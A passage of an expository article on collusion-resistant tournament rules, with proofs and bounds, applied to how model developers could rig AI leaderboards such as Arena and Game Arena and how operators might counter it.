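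So the conjecture leaves no freedom. If any rule limits all coalitions to one half, then the rule that uses these chances does too, and one tournament in which it fails is enough to refute the conjecture. A computer search found such a tournament with only six entrants. Suppose that one owner has Birch, Cedar and Elm:

| Entrant | Beats | Chance if all play honestly | Chance if Birch throws its match to Elm |
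|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | Cedar, Dogwood, Elm, Fir | 3/9 | 1/3 |
| Cedar | Ash, Dogwood, Elm | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Elm | Ash, Fir | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ash | Birch | 3/9 | 0 |
| Dogwood | Ash, Elm, Fir | 1/9 | 0 |
| Fir | Ash, Cedar | 1/9 | 0 |

A single thrown match raises the owner's chance from 4/9 to 1, a gain of 5/9. The throw only turns the owner's three entrants into a cycle, where each beats one of the other two, and it doesn't make anyone a Condorcet winner. Each outsider loses to two of the three.

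The proof extends this failure to every Condorcet-consistent rule by replacing each entrant with 313 copies, which is enough to force any rule's chances close to those of the linear program. The six entrants become 1,878 and the coalition of three becomes 939. No Condorcet-consistent rule can limit 939 colluders in a field of that size to a gain of one half.

The circle alone shows that 939 colluders can gain 0.4997, and the new argument raises this only slightly, to about 0.5002. The authors did not look for the smallest coalition for which the conjecture fails, and they admit that it is hard to imagine 939 teams colluding in a real tournament. Arena's text leaderboard has fewer than half that many models. Still, a brute-force search would never have found the result. In the authors' own searches, many rules seemed to limit coalitions to a gain of one half in fields of up to seven entrants.

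### A limit for coalitions of any size

The same linear program leads to a rule that limits every coalition's gain to two thirds. Under the linear-programming rule itself, a coalition that can create a Condorcet winner already has at least a one-half chance of winning, so it gains at most one half by creating one. Larger gains may be possible from throws like Birch's, for which nobody has proved a limit below 1.

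The solution is to dilute the rule. A Condorcet winner still takes the title. If there is none, the organiser uses the linear-programming rule with probability $c$ and otherwise picks any entrant at random. There are then two cases:

- A coalition that creates a Condorcet winner had a chance of at least $c/2$ beforehand, so it gains at most $1 - c/2$.
- A coalition that doesn't create one can affect only the linear-programming part, so it gains at most $c$.

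Both limits equal two thirds at $c = 2/3$. A better analysis would lower this number, because the second case assumes that a coalition might gain everything under the linear-programming rule. If the 5/9 from the six-entrant example turned out to be that rule's worst case, a suitable mixture would limit every coalition to 10/19, or about 53%.

The two-thirds rule isn't monotone. In some tournaments an entrant can raise its own chance by losing on purpose, so even an owner with a single entrant can have a reason to throw matches.

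The random bracket is monotone, but it offers almost no protection against very large coalitions. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* includes a tournament in which a large coalition can gain almost everything under the bracket, and also under Randomized King-of-the-Hill. It's easy to see how this can happen in a bracket. Suppose that an owner has one star that beats every outsider, and fills half of a very large field with weak entrants that beat the star and lose to every outsider. The star meets a teammate in the first round with a chance of 1/2, in the second with a chance of 1/4 and in the third with a chance of 1/16. It survives all its rounds with a chance of about

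$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{15}{16} \times \cdots \approx 0.35.$$

The weak entrants have almost no chance of winning themselves. If they all throw their matches against the star, it is certain to win, and the owner's chance of winning rises by 65 percentage points. If the weak entrants make up 90% of the field, the star has only a 0.3% chance when everyone plays honestly, so throwing the matches raises the owner's chance by nearly 100 points.

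### Three colluders

The circle of five entrants shows that three colluders can gain at least 2/5 under any Condorcet-consistent rule. In *Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match*, Dinev and Weinberg (2023) proved that the worst case is exactly 31/60, or about 52%, for Randomized Death Match, which keeps eliminating the loser of a randomly chosen match.

The worst-case example has five entrants. One owner has Ash, Birch and Cedar, and the outsiders are Dogwood and Elm. Ash beats both outsiders but loses to Birch and Cedar. Birch and Cedar both lose to both outsiders. Birch beats Cedar, and Dogwood beats Elm. If Birch and Cedar throw their matches against Ash, Ash beats every other entrant and becomes the Condorcet winner.

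If they play honestly, the owner's chance depends on who goes out first. Ten pairs are equally likely to play the first match:

| First entrant out | Pairs that lead to this | Owner's chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2 | 0 |
| Birch | 2 | 2/3 |
| Cedar | 3 | 2/3 |
| Dogwood | 1 | 1/2 |
| Elm | 2 | 1/2 |

The weighted average is 29/60, so the fix gains the owner 31/60.

The proof that no tournament is worse also looks at the first match. Let $\alpha$ be the largest possible gain in a field of a given size, and let $m$ be the number of matches that coalition members would lose to outsiders in the worst tournament of that size. If the first match is one of these $m$, only two colluders remain, and they can gain at most one third. Three more possible first matches are internal to the coalition, and Dinev and Weinberg show that these contribute at most 7/3 in total. Any other first match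 leaves all three colluders in a smaller field, where they can't gain more than $\alpha$. Putting these together gives

$$(m+3)\,\alpha \le \frac{7}{3} + \frac{m}{3}.$$

For $m \ge 5$, this means $\alpha$ is at most one half. Dinev and Weinberg then check the eleven possible patterns with $m \le 4$ individually. Only the pattern in which two outsiders each beat two of the colluders reaches 31/60.

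Ash, Birch and Cedar are useful to each other because Ash beats outsiders that its teammates can't beat. Clones don't have this advantage. Dinev and Weinberg prove that under Randomized Death Match, any number of clones with identical results against outsiders gain nothing by fixing the matches among themselves. An outsider's chance of winning doesn't depend on which clone beats which, so the clones' joint chance doesn't either. The same is true in a random bracket, since any clone that advances has the same prospects as the one it knocked out. Clones can gain under a most-wins rule, where nine of ten clones can lose to the tenth and give it nine wins.

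### Doing better than 31/60

Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup (2024), in *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three*, brought the limit for three colluders down to one half. Their rule, SignificantOnly, concentrates on tournaments that almost have a Condorcet winner. An entrant with exactly one defeat forms a critical pair with the entrant that beat it, because a throw by that entrant would make it a Condorcet winner. An entrant with exactly two defeats forms a critical trio with the two that beat it. The rule needs at least six entrants and works as follows:

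- If there is a Condorcet winner, it takes the title.
- If there are two or three critical pairs, they contain exactly three entrants between them, and each of these has a chance of 1/3.
- If there is one critical pair, its members have a chance of 1/3 each, any other members of critical trios have 1/9 each, and the remaining entrants share what is left.
- If there are only critical trios, each of their members has a chance of 1/6, and the remaining entrants share what is left.
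- If there are no critical pairs or trios, everybody has the same chance.

The chances never add up to more than 1, because at most six entrants can belong to critical pairs and trios. A critical pair has a joint chance of at least two thirds and a critical trio at least one half, so a pair gains at most one third by creating a Condorcet winner, and a trio at most one half. Mikšaník and colleagues show that no other way of fixing matches gains them more. A trio gains exactly one half in a tournament of six entrants who all belong to critical trios and each have a chance of 1/6.

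SignificantOnly is monotone and resists manipulation by pairs as well as the random bracket does, but few organisers would want to use it. If every entrant has lost at least three matches, which can easily happen in a large field, the rule picks the winner uniformly at random, so an entrant that lost all its matches is as likely to win as the strongest one.

For larger coalitions, Mikšaník and colleagues generalise the random bracket. Instead of pairs, groups of $d$ entrants meet at each stage. An entrant that beats the rest of its group goes through, and if there is no such entrant, a random member does. Against a coalition of $k \le d$, the gain is at most

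$$1 - \frac{2\,d(d-1)\cdots(d-k+1)}{d^{\,k+1}}.$$

The proof divides the field into the $d$ sections that each send one entrant to the final group. The probability that the colluders all start in different sections is at least $d(d-1)\cdots(d-k+1)/d^k$. If they do, they can meet only in the final, where collusion matters only if at least two of them get there. A random draw would already give those colluders at least a $2/d$ chance of winning, so the coalition gains at most $1 - 2/d$. In all other cases, the proof assumes the largest possible gain.

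With three colluders, the bound is 0.852 for groups of three and 0.808 for groups of five. Mikšaník and colleagues suspect that the true values are lower but conjecture that they stay above one half. The bound is useful mainly because it does not depend on the number of entrants. These rules were the first explicit family of monotone, Condorcet-consistent rules with a bound below 1 for every coalition size.

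The table compares the lower limit from the circle with what these rules guarantee. For 5 and 27 colluders, the monotone rule is the generalised bracket with the best choice of $d$.

| Colluders | No Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee less than | Best monotone rule | Two-thirds rule (not monotone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.444 | 0.936 | 0.667 |
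| 27 | 0.491 | 0.998 | 0.667 |

With 27 colluders, the monotone rule's guarantee is almost useless, and the only useful guarantee comes from a rule that sometimes rewards losing on purpose.

A computer might narrow the gap for three colluders. Mikšaník and colleagues show how to extend a good rule for a small field to a larger one. They divide the larger field at random into as many groups as the small rule has entrants, pick a finalist from each group, and apply the small rule to the finalists. Colluders rarely land in the same group, so the guarantee gets only slightly worse. A suitable rule for 25 entrants that limits three colluders to 2/5 would give a limit of 0.496 for every larger field, just below the current record. But 25 entrants can produce $2^{300}$ different tournaments, too many to check one by one.

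### Gains as multiples

Limiting the colluders' gain to one third offers outsiders little reassurance if the colluders started with no chance of winning. Suppose one owner enters Ash and Cedar in a four-entrant knockout bracket against Dogwood and Elm. Ash beats Dogwood, Dogwood beats Elm, and Elm beats Ash. Cedar beats Ash and loses to the other two. A champion needs two wins, and Ash and Cedar can each beat only one opponent, so the owner can't win if both play honestly. If Cedar throws its match to Ash, Ash can win the title by meeting Cedar in the first round and Dogwood in the final, which raises the owner's chance from zero to one third.

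Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang (2025), in *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness*, therefore propose to limit the factor by which a coalition can multiply its joint chance of winning. A Condorcet-consistent rule can't keep this factor below 3/2, because in the usual circle of three some pair has a joint chance of at most two thirds and can raise it to 1. The random bracket has no finite limit, as the example shows. The paper's own rule has a limit of 3.5. It gives each entrant a score that grows roughly geometrically with its number of wins, and picks the champion with probability proportional to score.

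In September 2026, Ding and colleagues proved that Randomized Death Match achieves the optimal factor of 3/2. In the four-entrant example, manipulation raises the owner's chance of winning under this rule from 2/9 to 1/3, exactly 3/2 times as much.

Their proof works by induction on the number of entrants. Let Cedar be the colluder that would win the match against Ash, and let $D$ be 3/2 times the pair's honest chance minus its chance after the fix. The aim is to show that $D$ is never negative. Write $\ell_x$ for the number of matches that entrant $x$ loses if everyone plays honestly. The rule is equally likely to start with any of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and sorting them by who goes out first gives

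$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,D = \left(\frac{\ell_C}{2} - 1\right)a + \left(\frac{\ell_A}{2} + 1\right)c + \sum_{v \text{ outside}} \ell_v D_v.$$

Here $a$ is Ash's chance of the title once Cedar is out, $c$ is Cedar's chance once Ash is out, and $D_v$ is the value of $D$ in the smaller field without $v$. By the induction hypothesis, no $D_v$ is negative. The only term that can be negative is the first, and only if Cedar has fewer than two defeats:

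- If Cedar has no defeats, it's a Condorcet winner, and there is nothing to gain.
- If Cedar has lost only to one outsider, the first term is at worst $-1/2$. But once that outsider is out, Cedar is a Condorcet winner, so the pair's honest chance is 1 and the outsider's $D_v$ is at least $3/2 - 1 = 1/2$. This makes up for the negative term. (If nobody beats the outsider, it takes the title whatever the pair does.)

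A limit on the factor by which a pair can multiply its chance of winning also limits its gain in percentage points. If the factor is at most $\delta$, the gain is at most $1 - 1/\delta$, because the pair's final chance can't exceed 1. For $\delta = 3/2$ this limit is again one third, so Randomized Death Match is optimal against pairs by both measures.

### How selfish the colluders are

All these results assume that a colluder doesn't mind losing the title to its partner. In 2024, Pennock and colleagues introduced a parameter $\lambda$ for colluders that do mind. An entrant will throw a match that lowers its own chance of the title by $x$ only if the pair's joint chance rises by more than $\lambda x$. With $\lambda = 0$, any joint gain is enough. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, an entrant becomes unwilling to give up any of its own chance. For values in between, the question is whether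 a rule can remove every incentive to collude.

The circle rules this out for small $\lambda$. If Ash throws its match to Birch, Birch becomes a Condorcet winner. Ash gives up its chance $r_A$, and the pair gains $1 - r_A - r_B$, so the rule deters them only if

$$1 - r_A - r_B \le \lambda r_A.$$

The same must hold for the other two pairs. The chances sum to 1, so adding the three inequalities gives $3 - 2 \le \lambda$. Therefore, no Condorcet-consistent rule can deter every pair if $\lambda$ is below 1. Pennock and colleagues conjectured that $\lambda = 1$ is enough, and used a computer to find suitable rules for up to six entrants.

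For larger fields, all the rules known in 2024 needed a $\lambda$ that grew in proportion to the number of entrants, usually because of the superman-kryptonite tournament, where Kryptonite can give up a tiny chance of winning to hand Superman a large one. In 2025, Pennock and colleagues published a rule that works for $\lambda = 11$ in fields of any size. It rewards an entrant for the strength of those it has beaten, so Kryptonite would have to give up a substantial chance of winning to help Superman.

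Ding and colleagues reduced this to $\lambda = 2$. Their rule also gives more credit for beating strong opponents, and it adds a bonus for an entrant that gave an opponent its only defeat. Throwing that match would make the opponent a Condorcet winner, so the bonus increases what the entrant would lose by throwing it.

A single owner doesn't mind which of its entrants wins, so it corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, where exact protection is impossible. Against such an owner, a rule built for $\lambda = 2$ helps only through the weaker limits that it implies. Ding and colleagues worked these out for coalitions of any size. If a rule deters all coalitions with selfishness $\lambda$, then no coalition can multiply its joint chance by more than $1 + \lambda$, because its members can't sacrifice more than the chance they had. And if no coalition can multiply its chance by more than $1 + \lambda$, none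 can gain more than

$$\frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}.$$

For $\lambda = 2$, these limits are a factor of 3 and a gain of two thirds. The converse of each implication is false. The random bracket limits a pair's gain but not the factor, and the 2025 rule with the factor of 3.5 still requires a $\lambda$ that grows with the number of competitors.

The new rule resists manipulation by a single owner much less well than a random bracket does. Ding and colleagues test it on a large field in which a star loses only one match, to a middling entrant. The middling entrant gets a 29% chance of the title, the star gets 13%, and the remaining 58% is spread evenly over the whole field. If the middling entrant throws its match, the star is certain to win. The star then gains 87 points, three times the 29 points the middling entrant loses, which is just too little to tempt a pair with $\lambda = 2$. But an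 owner of both would raise its chance of the title from 42% to 100%, a gain of 58 points, while a random bracket never lets a pair gain more than 33 points.

Even the best conceivable rule, one for $\lambda = 1$, would imply only a limit of one half. Pennock and colleagues warn against treating such a guarantee as an approximation to the $\lambda = 0$ case. They intend $\lambda$ to describe how the entrants behave, so an organiser who faces selfless colluders may do better with a different rule.

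### More than one prize

In many contests, places below first also matter. In football's English Premier League, the top four clubs qualify for the Champions League and the bottom three drop to a lower division. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules with Multiple Prizes* (Dale, Fielding and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to study coalitions in such contests. Its rules produce a full ranking, each place has a prize between 0 and 1, and a coalition tries to maximise its members' expected total winnings.

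Their rule, Nested Randomized King of the Hill, picks a random entrant as the pivot. Everyone who beat the pivot ranks above it, and everyone who lost to it ranks below. The rule then repeats this within each group until every entrant has a place. This is quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list.

Under this rule, a pair can't gain more than one third of the difference between the top and bottom prizes, as long as a higher place never gets a smaller prize than a lower one. The proof follows the one for the original King-of-the-Hill rule, with the pivot in place of the prince, and again shows that the chance that a fix can help is at most one in three. Dale and colleagues add that when a fix does help, it gains at most the full difference between the top and bottom prizes.

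Coalitions of every size gain nothing under one prize schedule, in which the prize falls in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last. Under Nested Randomized King of the Hill, an entrant with $w$ wins in a field of $n$ has an average rank of exactly $n - w$, so each extra win is worth one place on average. Throwing a match inside the coalition moves a win from one member to another, which changes neither their total wins nor their total expected prize. Throwing a match to an outsider only loses the coalition a win. This is the only result so far in which a Condorcet-consistent rule gives colluders who pool their winnings no incentive to cheat.

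If every prize is within $\varepsilon$ of this even scale, $k$ colluders can gain at most $2k\varepsilon$. For example, five colluders can gain at most 0.1 if every prize is within 0.01 of the scale. The bound is not useful for a winner-take-all contest, because the second-place prize is almost 1 below the even scale.

The random bracket works less well when there are several prizes. *Extending Randomized Single Elimination Bracket to Multiple Prize Vectors*, by Graf, McDowell and Schechter Vera, gives two ways to extend it to full rankings. One version limits a pair's gain to one half, and both limit it to one third for certain prize schedules, but pairs can manipulate both when prizes decrease by equal amounts from each rank to the next.

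The zero-gain result also depends on adding up the colluders' prizes, but a developer might care only about its highest-ranked model. If Cedar throws its match to Ash under Nested Randomized King of the Hill, Ash moves up one place on average and Cedar moves down one. The total stays the same, but a developer that wants to advertise Ash benefits.

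## Which assumptions of the proofs an arena breaks

The theory assumes that colluders are selfless, which fits a developer's models well. The proofs also assume that colluders decide the results of their own matches, that an undefeated entrant always takes the title, that the organiser doesn't know who is colluding, and that the list of entrants is fixed. These four assumptions all fail on an arena, though not always in the developer's favour.

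### An arena counts wins

A random bracket limits a colluding pair's gain to one third because it eliminates entrants, often before the colluders can meet. An arena eliminates no models and uses every vote. If every pair of models receives the same number of votes, the arena ranks models by total wins.

To see why, suppose that there are $m$ models and that each pair receives $s$ votes. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores reproduce the number of votes $W_i$ that each model won, so

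$$W_i = s \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}.$$

Now add $s/2$ to both sides, as if the model had also played $s$ votes against itself and won half of them. The sum then runs over all $m$ models:

$$W_i + \frac{s}{2} = s \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}.$$

The right-hand side is now the same increasing function of $\beta_i$ for every model, so a model with more wins must have a higher score. Statisticians have known this for decades, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls it a "familiar result".

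The win totals determine the scores as well as the order. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) illustrates this with a circle of defeats. If one vote for Ash over Birch, one for Birch over Cedar and one for Cedar over Ash are all reversed, each model loses one win and gains another, so no total or score changes. The proofs about brackets depend on who beat whom, which doesn't affect an arena's scores once the win totals are fixed.

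An arena can therefore rank a Condorcet winner below another model. Suppose that each pair receives 100 votes. Ash beats both Birch and Cedar by 51 to 49, and Birch beats Cedar by 90 to 10. Birch has 139 votes in total and Ash has 102, so Birch ranks first, about 93 points ahead of Ash. The fitted scores predict that Birch would beat Ash 63% of the time, although Ash won 51 of their 100 votes.

Such a result needs either luck or voters whose preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the model describes voters correctly, the entrant with the highest true score beats every other entrant more than half the time, and with enough votes it ranks first. But each pair gets few votes and the margins are small, so an arena's recorded votes will rarely contain a Condorcet winner. Suppose the best model's true win rates against the next 19 are spread evenly from 52% to 58%. With 100 votes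 per pair, its chance of winning a majority against all 19 is about 1%.

Neither half of the theory's main result carries over to an arena. The one-third limit on a pair's gain applies to brackets and a few other special rules, none of which works like an arena. The proof that no rule can do better covers only Condorcet-consistent rules, so it doesn't settle whether an arena does better or worse.

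The results for most-wins rules fit an arena more closely. With a single vote per pair of models, an arena ranks models by their number of wins, so in a large field two colluding models can raise their combined chance of first place by almost 100 percentage points. Schneider and colleagues proved this using a circle of tied entrants, which also works with many votes per pair, for instance if every match in the circle ends 60–40. If two colluding models then shift even a few votes from one to the other, the model that gains votes takes first place alone.

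### How far a thrown match moves a score

Real models are rarely exactly tied, so the developer's gain depends on how many points a fixed match is worth. No published paper seems to give a figure, but it can be calculated from the equations above.

Suppose that all $m$ models are equally good, that each pair is compared in $s$ votes, and that one developer owns $k$ of the models. The developer makes its other $k-1$ models lose every vote against its favourite, and all other votes split evenly. The favourite would have won half of its votes against those models without rigging, so rigging gives it $(k-1)s/2$ extra wins.

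To turn wins into points, note that when two scores are close, the chance of winning is nearly a straight line:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta_i - \beta_j}{4}.$$

Only differences between scores matter, so we can let all the scores add up to zero. Putting the straight line into the equation for $W_i$ then gives

$$W_i \approx \frac{s(m-1)}{2} + \frac{sm}{4}\,\beta_i.$$

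Each extra win is therefore worth $4/(sm)$, and the favourite's score rises by

$$\frac{(k-1)s}{2} \times \frac{4}{sm} = \frac{2(k-1)}{m}.$$

One unit equals about 174 points on Arena's scale, so this is about $347(k-1)/m$ points. Each sibling drops by $347/m$ points, and outsiders' scores don't change.

| Models in the field | Models the developer owns | Points the favourite gains |
|---|---|---|
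| 20 | 2 | 17 |
| 200 | 5 | 7 |
| 427 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 427 | 27 | 21 |

The straight-line approximation is very accurate for shifts of this size. For two siblings in a field of 20, solving the full equations gives the same 17 points.

On Arena's November leaderboard of 427 models, Meta's Muse Wonder was 15 points behind the leader. By this formula, Meta would have needed about 19 siblings as good as Muse Wonder, all losing every vote to it, to close the gap. Weaker siblings would contribute less, because they already lose most of their votes to the favourite. On the other hand, an extra win is worth more in a field with large differences in strength. Both effects appear in a more general version of the formula. If $p_j$ is the favourite's honest chance of beating model $j$, its score rises by roughly

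$$\frac{\sum_{\text{siblings}} (1 - p_j)}{\sum_{\text{all opponents}} p_j (1 - p_j)}.$$

Whether a few points matter also depends on how much the scores vary by chance. With equal models, the standard error of a score is about $2/\sqrt{sm}$, so the fix shifts the favourite by $(k-1)\sqrt{s/m}$ standard errors. In a field of $m = 20$ models with $s = 100$ votes per pair, a developer with $k = 2$ models can shift its favourite by 2.2 standard errors by throwing one match. On a normal approximation, this would raise the chance that one of the two siblings finishes first from 10% to about 65%.

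That gain is much larger than any bracket could allow. A random bracket would give these two siblings no gain, because when all the models are equally strong, it makes no difference which sibling advances. An arena adds up the votes, so a win over a sibling counts as much as a win over a rival.

The effect nearly disappears in a large field. With 427 equal models and 100 votes per match, throwing one match raises the pair's joint chance of first place by less than a percentage point, from about 0.5% to 1%.

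Collecting more votes would not help the operator here. The number of votes per pair, $s$, cancels out of the formula for the shift, while the standard error shrinks as $s$ grows. A rigged match therefore decides the order more reliably on a site with more data.

### Models don't decide the votes

The proofs assume that a colluder can choose to lose a particular match. On an arena, users decide who wins, and a model receives the user's prompt but isn't told which model it is up against. If one of a developer's models were instructed to answer badly, it would therefore answer badly against every opponent, not just the developer's other models.

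A sibling that loses every vote doesn't help the favourite. Each of the other models, including the favourite, gains about $s/2$ wins from it, so the sibling drops to the bottom and the order above it stays the same.

The developer therefore needs the sibling to lose selectively. An arena sends the same prompt to both models in a battle, so a developer that runs both on its own servers could in principle look for identical prompts that arrive at nearly the same moment and return a poor answer from the sibling. Users might still prefer the poor answer, call a tie or decide that both answers are bad. If the rigging raises the favourite's win rate against its siblings from 50% to $r$, the developer gets a fraction $2r - 1$ of the gain it would get from a 100% win rate. A win rate of 75% gives half of that gain.

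An operator that looked for this would have a good chance of finding it. Suppose two models have equal scores, but one wins 75 of the 100 votes between them. The standard deviation of the vote count is 5, so the result is five standard deviations from the expected 50. Voters with unusual tastes might occasionally produce such a result, but they are unlikely to produce one for every pairing of the same favourite with a sibling. The developer could instead influence the voters, which doesn't require the two siblings to meet.

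A developer would have more control in a contest where the models' own play decides the result. In Game Arena, for example, models play chess, poker and other games against each other. Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, runs the ranking. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes its state in November 2026, after 147,015 contests in ten games. Game Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results, counts a draw as half a win and gives each game the same total weight.

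All 39 models on its combined leaderboard come from four developers: OpenAI has 14, Anthropic 12, Google 8 and xAI 5. Of the 741 possible pairs, 195, or about a quarter, match two models from the same developer, so a coalition could in theory change the rankings a lot. OpenAI's best entry, GPT-6 Astra, was fourth with 313 points. If OpenAI's other 13 models lost every game to it, the general formula suggests it would gain about 90 points, assuming that every pair plays equally often. That would move it up to second, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (361) and Claude Fable 5.2 (356) but still behind Gemini 4 Carbon (424).

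This calculation only illustrates what the mathematics allows. The siblings would still have to recognise GPT-6 Astra, and 13 models that never win a game against it would attract attention. Game Arena also schedules fewer games between models whose order is already clear, so the equal-games assumption is only approximate. But the calculation shows that a developer has far more to gain from fixed matches on a board where it owns a third of the entrants than on one with hundreds of rivals.

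### When the organiser knows who owns what

The lower bound of one third also depends on the organiser not knowing who might collude. Any two of Ash, Birch and Cedar might be colluding, so the rule has to guard against three possible pairs, and the three requirements conflict. An arena operator usually knows which developer submitted a model. If Ash and Cedar belong to one owner and Birch to another, the rule only has to guard against collusion between Ash and Cedar, so there are no conflicting requirements.

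A simple rule then leaves an owner nothing to gain from matches between its own entrants. Each entrant's score is the share of other owners' entrants that it beat. The owner of the highest-scoring entrant wins, and the title goes to that owner's entrant with the most wins overall. Lots break ties between owners and between the winning owner's entrants.

This rule is Condorcet-consistent. A Condorcet winner has beaten all its outsiders, so its share is 100%. Two owners can't both have an entrant with a 100% share, because those two entrants met and one of them lost. The Condorcet winner's owner therefore wins, and the Condorcet winner takes the title because it has more wins than any of its siblings.

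An owner gains nothing by fixing matches between its own entrants, however many it has, because its chance of winning depends only on matches against outsiders. The internal matches decide only which of its entrants takes the title. The owner also can't gain by losing to an outsider, since that can only lower its own entrant's share or raise a rival's.

In the circle, Ash beat Birch, the only model with a different owner, so the owner of Ash and Cedar is certain to win without fixing any matches. In a random bracket, that owner has only a two-thirds chance of winning if everyone plays honestly, and so has a reason to cheat.

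This argument doesn't seem to appear in the published literature, although the problem does. Ding and Weinberg imagine a company that sponsors two eSports teams. An organiser could easily find out which two, yet the paper's guarantee covers every pair of teams. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues still defined all three of their measures of manipulation over every possible coalition up to a given size. This makes sense in sport, where any two clubs might make a secret deal.

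An arena could use the same idea by leaving out votes between siblings, so that each model's score depends only on battles against other developers' models. A large board would lose few votes this way. If every pair received the same number of votes, a developer with 30 of 427 models would lose about 7% of each model's votes. On Game Arena, the operator would have to discard about a quarter of the pairings, and could then compare siblings only through their common opponents.

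The operator has to identify each model's owner correctly, which can be difficult. A developer might enter a model through another company, and many models are modified versions of someone else's open-weight model. If a start-up fine-tunes one of Meta's models and enters the result, the operator must decide whether to count it as a sibling of Meta's own models. If it isn't counted as one, Meta and the start-up can help each other, but counting it as one throws away votes that were probably honest.

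Alliances between separate owners are harder to handle because the operator may have no way of knowing about them. If Ash, Birch and Cedar have three different owners and any two might make a deal, the original proof applies again, and no Condorcet-consistent rule can limit the gain to less than a third. The rule above does much worse because it becomes a most-wins rule when every owner has a single entrant, and two allies can gain almost the entire title under a most-wins rule.

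The rule also disadvantages owners with few entrants. Birch has the same record as Ash and Cedar, one win and one defeat, but it has no chance of winning because its two rivals share an owner. An owner with many entrants gets many chances at the highest share, and its entrants never have to beat each other. So although the rule removes the reason to fix matches, it gives developers another reason to enter more models.

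### Fixed fields and knockout contests

None of the theorems measures what an owner gains by adding an entrant, which on an arena is often easier than fixing a match. Even in a random bracket where every match is played honestly, an owner with two of eight equal entrants is twice as likely to win as an owner with one. Arena's leaderboard grows whenever a developer submits a model. Plomecka and colleagues report that Game Arena went from 23 models to 39 in six waves of additions, and that its organisers retired six models before every pair had met.

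The theory does apply to a knockout contest between AI models, where the field is fixed and losers are eliminated. Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a knockout chess exhibition for eight models. Two were from OpenAI (o3 and o4-mini) and two were from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The others were Grok 4, Claude 4 Opus, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. PedroPinhata (2025) reported in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* that all four quarter-finals ended 4–0. Both OpenAI models advanced, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

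The two OpenAI models then met in a semi-final, which o3 won 4–0. Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena* calls it "not even close". In the other semi-final, Grok 4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro 3–2 after a deciding game. o3 also won the final 4–0, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*, so it won all twelve of its games.

OpenAI had no reason to fix the semi-final between its two models, because the stronger one, o3, went through and won the title. In the proof for random brackets, this counts as a good bracket. It would have been a bad one if o3 had beaten o4-mini but then lost to Grok 4. OpenAI might then have gained by sending o4-mini to the final instead, if o4-mini could beat Grok 4.

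Google's two models would also have met in a semi-final if Gemini 2.5 Flash had not lost its quarter-final to Grok 4. So the bracket put each pair of siblings in the same half of the draw. If the organisers wanted to prevent collusion, they should have put siblings in opposite halves. Siblings could then meet only in the final, where their owner wins whatever happens, so fixing the match gains nothing. This works for any number of owners as long as none has more than two entrants. An owner with three or more would have at least two in one half, and those two could meet before the final. Separating siblings also keeps the contest Condorcet-consistent, because an entrant that beats everyone wins any bracket.

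Game Arena's official ranking comes from an all-play-all system, not from the exhibition. Google described this system in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced the event, and said that every pair of models would play over a hundred matches. The organisers later put the number at more than 40, in a statement that Chessdom quotes. An all-play-all ranking is close to a win count, so the bracket theorems apply to the exhibition but not to the official ranking.

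Google used the same format again in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a three-day poker knockout for the top eight models on the poker leaderboard. A contest like this has two stages, as Olympic badminton did in 2012. If organisers also use leaderboard positions to set the draw, a model could benefit from ranking lower and getting an easier path, and the format would no longer be monotone. On the last day, Google also had the two leaders of the chess ranking play each other. Both were its own models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, so Google was certain to win.

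How much a pair could gain in a knockout depends on how predictable the matches are. Hays and colleagues reported that Arena's first-place model had a 58% chance of beating the twentieth. Suppose that the top twenty models entered a random bracket and a single user's vote decided each match. If no model had more than a 58% chance of winning any match, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.08, and Ding and Weinberg's bound would limit a pair's gain to about 3 percentage points.

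A sensible organiser would want more than one vote per match, but extra votes increase how much a pair can gain by fixing matches. If 101 users voted on each match, a model with a 58% chance of winning a single vote would win the match about 95% of the time. The limit on a pair's gain would then rise to about 28 percentage points, close to the limit of one third that applies when everyone knows the results in advance.

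## Theory and simulation of entering extra copies of a model

A developer can raise its chance of first place by entering the same model more than once, without influencing any votes. Hays and colleagues modeled this mathematically in a March 2026 paper that later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. They assume that each developer decides only how many copies of each of its models to submit.

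### What developers choose and what they want

Each developer has a small number of distinct models and can submit any number of copies of each, including none. The operator can't tell which entries are copies. Every pair of entries receives $s$ votes, and the operator ranks the entries by Bradley-Terry score.

Hays and colleagues chose their assumptions to favour the operator. They assume that voters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that votes are independent, and that copies share the true score of the original. They also assume that true scores lie within a fixed range, so even the weakest model wins some votes against the strongest. Under these assumptions, an arena with unlimited votes would put models of different quality in the right order, so a copy can help its owner only through luck.

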